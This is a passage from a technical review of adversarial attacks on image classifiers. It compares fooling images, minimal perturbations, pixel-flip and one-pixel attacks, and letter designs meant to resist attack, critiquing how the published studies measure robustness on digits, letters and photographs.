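In fewer than 50 generations, the direct encoding produced images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. None of them looked like digits. The pattern-based images contained strokes and bars but were no easier to read, though those for "1" tended to have vertical bars and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. On AlexNet, the direct encoding reached 99 per cent confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes.

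Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, which might let a network overfit. They tested this idea with AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The direct encoding's poor results on AlexNet seem to support the idea, but the pattern-based results do not.

Their preferred explanation applies to both networks. A classifier learns boundaries dividing all possible images among its classes. The region assigned to a class can be much larger than the part that real examples occupy, so an image deep inside the region can receive high confidence even if it resembles none of them. A model that also estimated how probable each image was could discount such answers, but in 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet.

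### Why 21.59 per cent does not mean that AlexNet was robust

The two AlexNet medians come from the same network, so the gap between them must come from the search. Changing pixels independently is a poor way to search the 196,608 values of a colour picture. Early in a run, a mutation alters about 78 values of a digit but nearly 20,000 of a colour picture, and the combined effect of these changes has to improve the confidence.

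Gradient ascent, which changes the pixels in the direction that raises the network's confidence in a class, did much better than directly encoded evolution. It started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added and reached 99.99 per cent confidence for the 20 classes that Nguyen and colleagues illustrated. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. AlexNet therefore had high-confidence fooling images that directly encoded evolution had failed to find.

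The confidence scores are not directly comparable either. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, a class needs a logit lead of 11.4 to reach 99.99 per cent confidence among ten classes and 16.1 among 1,000. The extra 4.7 is the logarithm of 999/9 and does not depend on the images. In practice, the wrong classes have different logits, and many ImageNet classes closely resemble each other. Evolution did especially badly on dogs and cats, perhaps because an image that scores highly for one breed also scores highly for similar breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that AlexNet had seen more pictures of these animals and overfitted less to them.

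For the photograph classifier, they also averaged the confidence over ten crops of each image: the centre, the four corners, and the mirror image of each. If nine crops score 100 per cent and the tenth scores 80, the average is 98. Static that depends on exact pixel positions may lose its high score when the image is shifted, while a repeating pattern is more likely to keep it.

A fairer standard is AlexNet's confidence on real photographs, which had a median of 60.3 per cent over all 50,000 validation images and 86.7 per cent over those it classified correctly. The pattern-based images, at 88.11 per cent, scored about as high as the correctly classified photographs. By this standard, AlexNet was also easy to fool, although evolving the images took many more generations than it did for digits.

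### Retraining and transfer

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to train networks to reject fooling images. They added pattern-based images to the training data under a new class, trained a new network, and evolved new images to fool it. For digits, they repeated this until they had fifteen networks, including the original. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in the newly evolved images fell to 72.5 per cent for the fourth network and 76.1 per cent for the seventh, but stayed above 97 per cent for every other network.

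For photographs, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number in an ordinary class, and did not help without this imbalance. Giving the fooling class extra weight did not help the digit reader.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests that pattern-based images may be easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits, which also consist of simple strokes on a plain background. The retrained AlexNet put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into the fooling class, although it had never seen images from that site and people could recognise what they showed. It had evidently learned how pictures made with this encoding generally look. This helps against images from the same generator but may not protect the network against gradient ascent.

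They also tested whether images evolved on one network fooled another with the same architecture but different random starting weights.

| | Digit networks | Photograph networks |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks give the same top label | 46.0% | 64.4% |
| Same label, with at least 99% confidence from both | 27.3% | 6.1% |

Fooling images made for photograph classifiers transfer better than those made for digit classifiers by the first measure and worse by the second, but neither measure settles the comparison. Two networks that answered at random would agree on a tenth of the digits but only a thousandth of the photographs, which makes the 64.4 per cent more impressive. Many of the AlexNet images could not pass the stricter test because they never reached 99 per cent even on the network they had evolved against.

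Transfer was weaker between different architectures. AlexNet gave the expected label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper photograph classifier, and GoogLeNet gave the expected label to 17.3 per cent of those evolved on AlexNet. Averaging the confidences of three photograph classifiers did not stop the attack. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 classes.

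### The distance from a real image to a mistake

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change to a real image that would produce a chosen wrong label, using the logit margin as their objective. Their networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had the same sequence of layers, but the CIFAR-10 network was wider. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, a much deeper network that takes 299×299 colour images. Their attacks succeeded on every image, so the average distances below include no failures. The distances are for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

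| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: pixels changed | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| Share of all pixels | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.46% |
| L2 distance | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L2 divided by √(number of values) | 0.063 | 0.0060 | 0.0019 |
| L∞ distance | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The comparison of L2 distances depends on whether they are adjusted for image size. Without adjustment, a digit needs 5.3 times as large a change as a CIFAR-10 photograph and 1.8 times as large a change as an ImageNet photograph. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the typical change per value. That square root is 28 for an MNIST image, 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 518 for an Inception input, which has 268,203 values. Per value, a digit needs 10.6 times as large a change as a CIFAR-10 photograph and 34 times as large a change as an ImageNet photograph. ImageNet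 photographs need a larger total change than CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller change per value.

An enlarged digit illustrates the case for dividing the L2 distance by the square root of the number of values. Suppose we copy each pixel of a digit into a 2×2 block, and the network averages each block before reading it. The enlarged digit looks the same and is no harder to attack, but the smallest successful perturbation has twice the L2 distance because four times as many values must change. The division removes this doubling.

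Real networks do not behave like that example, however. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared attacks on the same kinds of images at different resolutions. In one set of untargeted attacks, the mean squared change per value fell from 0.000667 at 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 pixels. If these figures are the images' side lengths, the typical change per value fell by a factor of 3.9, while the total L2 distance rose, though not steadily, by a factor of 1.6. Larger images therefore tend to look more robust when measured by raw L2 distance and more fragile when measured by the divided distance. The fair ratio between digits and ImageNet photographs probably lies between 1.8 and 34, a range that favours digits at both ends.

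Whether a photograph or a digit looks more robust can depend on whether changed pixels are measured by number or as a share of the image. An ImageNet photograph needs 26 times as many changed pixels as a digit, but a much smaller share of its pixels. Carlini and Wagner made a similar point and warned that results for different models are not directly comparable. The share also depends on the target class. For the hardest target, the attack changed 4.2 per cent of a digit's pixels and 5.8 per cent of a photograph's, so the photograph looks more robust by either measure, but the hardest of 100 sampled ImageNet classes is likely to be a more extreme case than the hardest of nine digits.

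The gap is clearest in L∞ distance. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a digit needs a change of about 41 steps, a CIFAR-10 photograph about 3 and an ImageNet photograph between 1 and 2. Image size explains some of this, because small changes to many values can add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph has about four times as many values as an MNIST digit. In the linear model behind the fast gradient sign method, that would cut the necessary change to a quarter if the weights were the same size, but the change fell to a twelfth. Image size alone therefore does not seem to account for the gap, although the weights in the two networks may differ in size.

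The difference in the networks' accuracy also confounds the comparison. The digit network classified 99.5 per cent of test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 80 per cent. An image that the network already misclassifies needs no change when the attacker may choose the easiest target. If a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images contributed distances of zero, the average L2 distance of 0.17 for easiest targets would rise to about 0.21 without them, still far below the 1.36 for digits. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by attacking only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

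The size of the gap also depends on how good the attack is. They compared their method with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. DeepFool's average distance was 2.11 on digits and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 2.5. For their own attack on the easiest target, the ratio was 8, because it reduced the distance by a much larger factor on photographs than on digits. A weaker attack can thus make the difference between the datasets look much smaller. This may help to explain why the total L2 distance seemed larger for photographs than for digits in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 figures, although the networks had changed as well.

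### Searching through a generator's images

Nesmachnow and Toutouh used a generative adversarial network instead of starting from noise or altering a real image. In such a network, a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, and a requested class. For the class "3", each latent vector should produce a different handwritten 3.

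Their evolutionary algorithm searched for latent vectors whose images confused a classifier. It selected parents in small tournaments, exchanged stretches of numbers between them and added random noise. They tried two fitness functions:

f₁ = 1 − highest confidence

f₂ = 1 − (highest confidence − second-highest confidence) + 1 − confidence of the requested class

Some invented confidences for a requested 3 show the difference:

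| Classifier's confidences | Answer | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" 0.98, "9" 0.01 | right, confident | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "3" 0.50, "9" 0.48 | right, unsure | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| "9" 0.98, "3" 0.01 | wrong, confident | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| "9" 0.50, "5" 0.48, "3" 0.01 | wrong, unsure | 0.50 | 1.97 |

f₁ rewards uncertainty and gives no credit for a wrong answer. f₂ also rewards low confidence in the requested class, but it is highest when two wrong classes are nearly tied. Neither function is designed to find the confident mistakes that Nguyen and colleagues looked for. Nesmachnow and Toutouh call the requested class the "target", but it is the class under attack. They accepted any wrong answer, so their attacks were untargeted.

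They saved every image produced during the search and calculated the proportion that the classifier got wrong. With f₁, this was 24 per cent for digits and 58 per cent for CIFAR-10 objects. With f₂, it was 35 and 75 per cent. A simpler local search with the same number of evaluations also produced about twice the proportion of misclassified images for objects as for digits, so the gap does not depend on the evolutionary algorithm. They concluded that object classifiers are more vulnerable, and suggested that recognising objects requires finer detail.

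The experiment cannot support such a general conclusion. Its digit classifier was a multi-layer perceptron, which has no convolutional layers, while its object classifier was ResNet56, a deep convolutional network. The object classifier also made many more mistakes before the attack, with an accuracy of 94.4 per cent compared with over 99 per cent for the digit classifier. The generators had different designs too, with latent vectors of 100 numbers for digits and 80 for objects, and one may have produced more ambiguous pictures than the other. The suggested explanation about detail is also doubtful, since the images measure 28×28 and 32×32 pixels.

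The percentages are shares of all the images saved, which differ from the usual success rates because a search that has found one good latent vector can go on to produce many similar images. They also vary greatly between classes. If the 1.5 million digits were evenly divided among the ten classes, the classifier got 72 per cent of the 3s wrong under f₂ but only 1.1 per cent of the 9s. For the photographs, the reported totals imply a range from about 61 per cent for trucks to 90 per cent for airplanes. The attack therefore did better on 3s than on trucks, although it did better on photographs than on digits overall.

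The most serious problem is that some of the labels treated as correct may be wrong. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no reader study. Looking at each of the 1.5 million digits for one second would take a person more than 400 hours. Without a reader study, a badly drawn 3 that looks like a 9 counts as a successful attack when the classifier calls it a 9. When the generator was asked for a 3, more than 70 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence mistakes were "9". Some of these images may be clear 3s, as the published samples are meant to show, but the total could include many generator errors.

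### Different questions about the same network

The results of these studies conflict less than they appear to, because each study tested something different. Nguyen and colleagues looked for images of any kind, however strange, that a classifier would label with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner measured how much a real image must be altered to change the classifier's label. Nesmachnow and Toutouh estimated how often a classifier's label differs from the one requested from a generator when a search is used to find such mismatches.

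A digit reader can resist small changes to real digits and still classify meaningless images as digits with high confidence. If real 7s lie far from the boundary of the region it assigns to "7", an attacker who starts from a real 7 needs a large change to alter the label. But if that region also extends far into the space of meaningless images, an attacker who starts from static can easily find an image that the reader confidently labels "7". The reader's confidence may also grow with distance from the boundary.

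Carlini and Wagner attacked a digit network starting from completely black and completely white images as well as from real digits. For each blank image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce each of the ten labels. None of the results was recognisable as the intended digit. An earlier attack from a blank image had produced recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack found smaller changes that did not resemble those digits. The network could therefore assign digit labels to meaningless images, even though it took comparatively large changes to fool it on real ones.

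The generator study falls between these cases. Its images should stay close to what the generator learned from real data, but there is no original image to measure a distance from. Its result depends on both how many ambiguous images the generator can make and where the classifier's boundaries lie. A higher percentage for objects is therefore compatible with a shorter distance to the boundary, but does not measure it.

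### More recent comparisons between convolutional networks

Several newer studies use convolutional networks for both characters and photographs, but some introduce other differences. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) tested an L0 attack on 18 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both MNIST networks were adversarially trained, but some of the photograph classifiers had ordinary training, so a comparison across the datasets would mix the effect of the images with that of the defence. Cinà, Villani and colleagues also counted each changed colour value separately, while Carlini and Wagner counted a changed colour pixel once.

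In *QShield* (2026), an ordinary convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 99.15 per cent on MNIST and 79.70 per cent on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 89.82 per cent of digits and 98.51 per cent of photographs, which makes the digits look harder to attack. The Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares and keeps the changes that help, succeeded on 51.81 per cent of digits and 30.10 per cent of photographs. It works within a fixed perturbation budget, and the larger budget customary for digits would be enough to produce this reversal, so the result need not mean that photographs resist black-box attacks better.

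Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, trained the same three types of convolutional network on several datasets, including MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST contains grey 28×28 pictures of clothing in ten classes and was designed to replace MNIST without changes to the network. Under projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the simplest network had a robust accuracy of 97.67 per cent on digits and 14.22 per cent on clothing. ResNet18, a deeper network, scored 84.14 and 10.68 per cent.

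The direction of this result is plausible, but the robust accuracy on digits is too high to believe. The networks had no defence, and Alzantot and colleagues' evolutionary attack had succeeded on every digit it tried with the same budget. Shankar and colleagues used an attack that moved each pixel by at most 1/35 of the budget per step, so a pixel needed at least 35 steps in the same direction to get from its original value to the limit. A short run could easily stop before finding an image that the network misclassified. On CIFAR-10 they used budgets of at most 16/255, or about 0.06, so those results are not directly comparable with the ones for digits.

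The closest match comes from Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. They were mainly interested in kernel machines, an older type of classifier that compares an input with stored training examples, but they also attacked two convolutional networks on three datasets. Fashion-MNIST supplied the clothing, KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters, and QMNIST digits from the same source as MNIST. All three have grey 28×28 images and ten classes, and the budget was the same, an L∞ distance of 8/255. Robust accuracy was as follows:

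| Network | Clothing | Japanese characters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 26.88% | 87.34% | 96.42% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.02% | 94.99% | 98.31% |

Image size, colour, number of classes, architecture and budget cannot explain these gaps. The networks also withstood the attack much better on Japanese characters than on clothing, so the gaps are not specific to the ten digits. The larger network was more robust than LeNet-5 on both sets of characters but lost almost all its accuracy on clothing, so testing only one architecture could give a badly wrong estimate of the gap.

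The attacks may have made character-reading networks look more robust than they are. Yadav and colleagues used untargeted attacks based on the cross-entropy loss, and these can stall when a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1. They checked their results with a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the outputs, but it used the same loss and could stall for the same reason. Still, high accuracy with perturbations this small fits earlier evidence. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L∞ distance of 0.13 to change a digit to its easiest wrong label, about four times the 0.031 that Yadav and colleagues allowed.

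Even in this well-matched comparison, clothing pictures contain more intermediate greys than handwriting, and some of their classes, such as shirts and pullovers, are hard to tell apart. In Shankar and colleagues' tests, the simplest network had a clean accuracy of 99.42 per cent on digits and 92.49 per cent on clothing. Either the extra greys or the similar classes could account for the fragility, and separating their effects requires experiments that change one while holding the other fixed. The clothing pictures also show isolated objects on a plain background, so they lack much of the variety of the natural images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

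## Attacks made for character images

Most of the attacks described so far adjust pixels by small amounts, which works on images with many shades of grey or colour. Software that reads cheques, number plates or invoices often binarises the scan, making every pixel black or white, before passing it to the network. An attacker then has to change some pixels enough to flip them from one to the other, which is hard to hide on a clean page.

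### When a pixel can only be flipped

If a character-reading network binarises its input, changing a pixel has no effect on the network's answer or confidence until the pixel crosses the threshold, when the confidence jumps to a new value. The slope that a gradient attack follows is therefore zero almost everywhere.

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, considered two ways of adapting existing attacks to binary images. The attacker can treat the image as greyscale, run an ordinary attack and round each pixel to black or white, but the rounding erases small changes. The attacker can instead enlarge each step until it flips a pixel, but gradient attacks usually change every pixel slightly, so this flips many of them.

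The attacker still has to choose which pixels to flip. A 28×28 digit image has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs and about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ sets of seven, far too many to try.

Few-pixel attacks on grey or colour images also have to choose a set of pixels, but can turn the choice into a smooth problem. In σ-zero, Cinà and colleagues replaced the count of changed values with a sum in which a change of size d contributes d²/(d² + 0.001). A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the attack can follow a gradient towards fewer changes. This does not work on a reader that binarises its input, because such a reader does not respond to the intermediate values that the search passes through.

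The change is also harder to hide, because a flipped pixel in the blank part of a page is a dot at full contrast. The L0 distance counts that dot the same as a flip that thickens a stroke by one pixel, though the thicker stroke is much less noticeable.

### SCAR

Balkanski and colleagues' attack, SCAR, is black-box and uses only the confidences. It measures the value of flipping a pixel p by its gain:

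gain(p) = confidence of the true class now − its confidence after flipping p.

A simple greedy version, called Vanilla-SCAR, tries flipping every pixel, keeps the flip with the largest gain, and repeats until the label changes or the number of flips reaches a limit. Seven flips take nearly 5,500 queries on an MNIST digit. Using the raw confidence does less harm here than in an evolutionary attack, because the greedy search depends only on which flip is best.

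The greedy version flips pixels wherever the gain is largest, including in the middle of the background. SCAR considers only pixels at the edge of a stroke, meaning those with at least one neighbour of the opposite colour among the eight around them. A flip there makes a small bump or notch in the stroke. This rule slightly increases the number of flips but makes them less noticeable, at least in the examples that Balkanski and colleagues show, though they did not test this with readers.

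SCAR also saves queries by first testing the pixels most likely to help. Pixels near a useful flip tend to be useful too, and a pixel with a large gain in one round tends to have a large gain in the next. After each flip, SCAR tries the eight neighbours of the flipped pixel and any pixels whose last recorded gain was at least 0.1. If any of these now has a gain of at least 0.1, SCAR flips the best one and skips the full scan. Otherwise it checks all the edge pixels. The fixed threshold probably makes this shortcut less useful at the start of an attack on a very confident network, since few single flips will lower a confidence of 0.99999 by 0.1.

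Balkanski and colleagues binarised MNIST and the lower-case letters of EMNIST, trained five kinds of classifier on each, and attacked ten correctly classified images per class. They limited the flips in each image to a fifth of the number of stroke pixels in the character. For a digit whose strokes cover about 19 per cent of the image, the figure given earlier for binarised MNIST, the limit is about 30 flips.

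They compared SCAR with two earlier attacks that can work by flipping pixels. SimBA picks pixels at random and keeps any flip that lowers the confidence of the true class. Pointwise first scatters black and white dots over the image until the network misreads it, then restores the dots one by one as long as the answer stays wrong. The approximate success rates were:

| Attack | Digits, convolutional network | Letters, LeNet-5 |
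|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-SCAR | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| SCAR | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Pointwise | 85% | 98% |
| SimBA | 40% | 65% |

The digit network had a clean accuracy of 99.0 per cent. Vanilla-SCAR succeeded on 80 per cent of the images by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels, and SCAR came close to that result with far fewer queries. SimBA also used few queries, but it accepted flips that barely helped and reached the limit on flips before the label changed, so allowing it more queries made no difference. Pointwise needed more flips than SCAR but fewer than SimBA.

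The 80 per cent figure comes from only 100 digits, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points. The result still shows that binarisation gives little protection against an attacker who can flip a few well-chosen pixels. Balkanski and colleagues also used SCAR against the text reader Tesseract and commercial cheque readers. They proved that some simple classifiers can withstand large numbers of flips.

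### One pixel on a photograph

Seven pixels may seem a lot compared with the best-known few-pixel attack on photographs. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel to any colour and reported that this moved 67.97 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images and 16.04 per cent of ImageNet test images to at least one wrong class.

Their attack uses differential evolution, a form of evolutionary search. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. From a population of 400, the algorithm makes each child by combining three randomly chosen candidates a, b and c:

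child = a + 0.5 × (b − c).

A child replaces its parent only if it has better fitness, meaning higher confidence in the target class for CIFAR-10 or lower confidence in the true class for ImageNet. The search runs for at most 100 generations.

The success rate of 67.97 per cent is the average for three networks on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set from the competition site Kaggle. Some images in this version are rotated, blurred or clipped, or already contain bad pixels, and the experiment included images that the networks had misclassified before the attack. On correctly classified images from the original test set, the success rates were 22.6, 35.2 and 31.4 per cent. The ImageNet figure comes from only 105 photographs, or about 17 successes. The average confidence in the wrong class was low, at 22.91 per cent, because the attack was designed only to lower the confidence in the true class.

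These results can't be compared directly with SCAR's seven flips. Su and colleagues fixed the number of pixels and measured how often the attack succeeded, whereas the digit result is the number of pixels needed to reach a certain success rate. The attacker also has many more possible changes to choose from in a colour image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, which gives around 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, while a binarised digit has 784. Finally, the photograph classifiers had accuracies between 83 and 87 per cent on clean images, so more of their images probably lay close to a class boundary.

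### Matched tests on digits and photographs

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) included digits in an early one-pixel test, reported in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*. They used two network designs and four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL10 (96×96 photographs) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They sampled pixels at random from each image and counted how many would change the label if set to an extreme value. These pixels were rarer in MNIST and STL10 than in CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They suggested that most MNIST pixels are background and matter little, and that a single pixel has less influence in the larger STL10 images.

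The SVHN images show the same ten digits as MNIST, but in colour and against real walls and doors, and they did not share MNIST's resistance to attack. This favours an explanation based on the pixels over one based only on digits being easy to tell apart, although house numbers are also harder to read than MNIST digits.

The test has a flaw that affects MNIST in particular. Normalisation makes some pixel values negative, and the test kept the sign of each normalised value. If black becomes negative, as is usual, the test could make a background pixel darker than black but never white, so it would have left out the white dots that an attacker would be most likely to add. Many of the changed values were also outside the range that a real image can have.

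Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, made a better-matched comparison by training the same design, Network in Network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacking the first 1,000 test images of each. Their own attack, CornerSearch, first tests each pixel separately at its extreme values. These are black and white for a digit, and the eight combinations of full and zero red, green and blue for a photograph. If no single change fools the network, the attack ranks the changes by how far they move the logits towards a wrong class. It then tries random combinations of the 100 best, favouring those near the top and gradually increasing the number of pixels.

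The median number of pixels changed depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 46 | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 attack | 44 | 11 |
| SparseFool | 12 | 12 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 7 | 2 |

JSMA and SparseFool show almost no difference between digits and photographs. The difference is clear with the two attacks that needed the fewest pixels, so JSMA and SparseFool were too weak to reveal it. The Carlini–Wagner row may be unreliable, because Carlini and Wagner changed only 16 pixels of a digit on average in their own tests, even with random target classes.

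The CornerSearch median of 2 pixels for photographs implies that changing a single pixel was enough for fewer than half of them. This also agrees with the lower figures from the one-pixel attack, with which Su and colleagues succeeded on 35.2 per cent of original CIFAR-10 images, using a network of the same design.

Colour accounts for some of the remaining gap. Two colour pixels contain six values, close to the seven changed in the median digit. CornerSearch minimised the number of pixels rather than values, so an attack designed to change few values might need fewer than six. Larger photographs required more changed pixels than digits did, but a smaller share of the image. In 224×224 photographs from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels, or 0.1 per cent of the image, compared with 0.9 per cent for digits and 0.2 per cent for CIFAR-10.

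Croce and Hein also tested attacks whose changes had to be hard to see. They limited each pixel's change according to how much the image varied around it, and did not change a pixel if it matched its neighbours along its row or column. On a digit, this excludes the blank background and the straight horizontal and vertical edges of strokes. When a gradient attack could change any 15 pixels of a digit freely, an ordinary network's robust accuracy fell to 3.6 per cent. Under the restrictions, it was 49.2 per cent with changes to up to 50 pixels. For photographs, robust accuracy was 7.0 per cent with 10 unrestricted pixels and 27.6 per cent with 100 restricted ones. The pixel budgets differ, but digits seem to offer fewer places to hide a change.

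More recent methods have not much reduced the number of pixels changed in attacks on digit images. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) attacked a small network on 100 MNIST images and changed about 11 pixels on average with its best method, compared with 17 and 29 for two alternatives. CornerSearch had averaged 9.2 pixels on a different network.

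### Arabic letters

Research on other scripts has mostly applied general attacks rather than designing new ones. In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) tested four small convolutional networks intended for phones and similar devices. They used an Arabic and a Farsi collection of handwritten letters, keeping only the Arabic characters from the Farsi one.

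The strongest attack was Pixle, which rearranges pixel values within an image. It succeeded on 94 to 100 per cent of the images in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. *Pixle* (2022) had reported similar results for photographs. The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tested, changing an average of 20 or 27 pixels depending on the network, and on 99.6 per cent of images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, changing an average of 59. These results do not establish which kind of image is easier to attack, because the success rates are so close to 100 per cent and El Khayati and colleagues did not report how many pixels the attack changed.

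The eighth combination was SqueezeNet on the Arabic collection, where Pixle succeeded only 11.44 per cent of the time. The other results for that collection make genuine resistance seem unlikely:

| Network | Random noise | Square Attack | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 96.27% | 96.27% | 99.78% |
| SqueezeNet | 92.07% | 94.01% | 11.44% |
| ShuffleNet | 96.28% | 96.28% | 99.47% |
| MnasNet | 89.73% | 96.75% | 99.93% |

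A network that misreads 92 per cent of letters after random noise is not generally robust. It may be less sensitive to rearranged pixels, or the attack may have failed for a technical reason.

The results for random noise are also surprising, since noise normally does far less harm than a deliberate attack. Under noise, MobileNet's accuracy was 3.54 per cent and ShuffleNet's was 3.57 per cent. Arabic has 28 letters, so a network that labelled every image as the same letter would score 3.57 per cent if the classes were the same size. The noise had apparently made the two networks' answers useless. El Khayati and colleagues say the attacked characters look almost unchanged, but they give neither a noise level nor a perturbation budget and did not test human readers. The noise may have been very strong, or the networks unusually fragile.

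Adversarial examples created on a fifth network were also tested on the other four. MobileNet read about 85 per cent of the Farsi collection correctly, while MnasNet read 4 per cent. The single-step and iterated gradient attacks gave almost identical results, so the extra steps seem to have added little.

### Pen strokes instead of pixels

A tablet can record handwriting as a sequence of pen positions rather than an image. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) reports attacks on networks that read such sequences, using Latin letters, digits and 3,755 Chinese characters. The results are not directly comparable with those for pixel images, but changes are hard to hide in both. A gradient attack that moves every recorded point by up to 5 per cent of the character's width makes a smooth stroke visibly shaky.

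Their attack edits the sequence instead. At each step, it estimates how strongly each point supports the correct class. It then deletes the point with the strongest support, never an endpoint, and inserts a new point halfway between the two neighbouring points with the weakest support. The number of points stays the same and the drawn shape changes little. For some characters, one deletion and one insertion were enough to change the label.

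On the digit network used to create the adversarial examples, the edits cut accuracy from 98.9 to 25.5 per cent, while the Carlini–Wagner attack cut it to 0.69 per cent. But the edits were more effective when Tamura and colleagues tested the same examples on a Transformer, a different type of network. The Transformer read 68.8 per cent of the edited digits correctly, compared with 97.1 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner ones. For Chinese characters, the corresponding figures were 47.9 and 93.0 per cent.

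This comparison is unfavourable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, because Tamura and colleagues set its minimum logit lead to zero. Carlini and Wagner had found that a larger lead made their adversarial examples transfer much better between digit networks. A fairer test would increase the lead until both attacks distorted the characters equally.

### Which letters resist

In *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023) compared how well different letters resist one attack on one network, whereas most of the studies above compare attacks or networks. They collected the capitals A to Z in 3,124 fonts from Google's library, as 64×64 images in pure black and white, and trained a small convolutional network that read 95.7 per cent of the test letters correctly. They then ran the iterated gradient sign method on each of the roughly 28,700 letters the network had read correctly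 and counted the steps until it misread the letter, with a higher count meaning a more resistant letter.

Each step changed every pixel by 1 per cent of the distance between black and white. The number of steps needed ranged from 1 to 32, and the median for most letters was between about 15 and 25. A letter that was misread after 18 steps, close to the average, had therefore changed by at most 0.18 at any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. This is similar to the L∞ distances of 0.13 to 0.16 that Carlini and Wagner needed for handwritten digits, so handwriting is not the only kind of character image that requires large perturbations.

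The network tended to misread decorative fonts after few attack steps and plain fonts after many. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that an unusual A lies far from the typical As and therefore closer to another letter's region. A plain A lies near the middle of its own region, and when the network does misread it, it often reads a letter of quite a different shape, such as G or F. The network's accuracy on a letter before the attack was a poor predictor of how many steps the attack needed. E had the lowest median number of steps, although the network's accuracy on unaltered Es was not low.

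After more than about 15 steps, the attacked letters looked like blurred versions of the originals, with grey pixels around the strokes rather than dots all over the image. This fits with SCAR's restriction to edge pixels, as both suggest that letters are vulnerable around their strokes. But the blur would not fool a character reader that binarises its input. Even after 32 steps, no pixel had moved more than 0.32 from pure black or white, so rounding at 0.5 would have restored every letter exactly. When Kataoka and colleagues tried forcing the attacked images to be black and white, the attack often added black specks to the background, and they dropped the restriction.

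They also tested whether a letter's shape alone predicts its resistance to attack. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a separate network on about 800 unattacked images to estimate how many steps an attack would need. The estimates clearly rose with the measured step counts, but they were often too high for the least resistant images, which were rare and varied.

### Designing more resistant letters

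A letter, unlike a dog in a photograph, can be redesigned to make it easier to classify. The 1968 font OCR-A, for example, was made for machine reading, with shapes that are easy to tell apart. Kataoka and colleagues tried to automate this kind of design. They first trained a generative adversarial network to produce realistic letters. They then replaced the network that judges the generator's images with a letter classifier whose weights were fixed, and trained the generator to make letters that the classifier recognised more easily.

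The attack needed an average of 17.8 steps on the original letters and 21.7 on the generated ones, and no generated letter took fewer than 10. Most of this improvement came from avoiding weak designs. For all but four letters, the most resistant generated image was not much better than the most resistant original. The generated letters were plain and resembled one another, so the added resistance came with a loss of variety.

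The letters were designed and tested with the same network, so they may suit that network in particular. A test on a second network would show whether they are more resistant in general.

Kataoka and colleagues also tried to create resistant characters by training a generator to maximise the resistance that their prediction networks estimated. It produced images of the letter A with noisy dots near the borders. These received high estimates, but attacks on them quickly succeeded. The generator had in effect found adversarial examples for the prediction networks.

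### Which classes replace which

The network usually misread an attacked letter as one of similar shape. It turned E into F 1,042 times, which is about nine in ten of the Es attacked, and D often became O. However, many pairs were strongly one-sided:

| Pair | First letter misread as second | Second letter misread as first |
|---|---|---|
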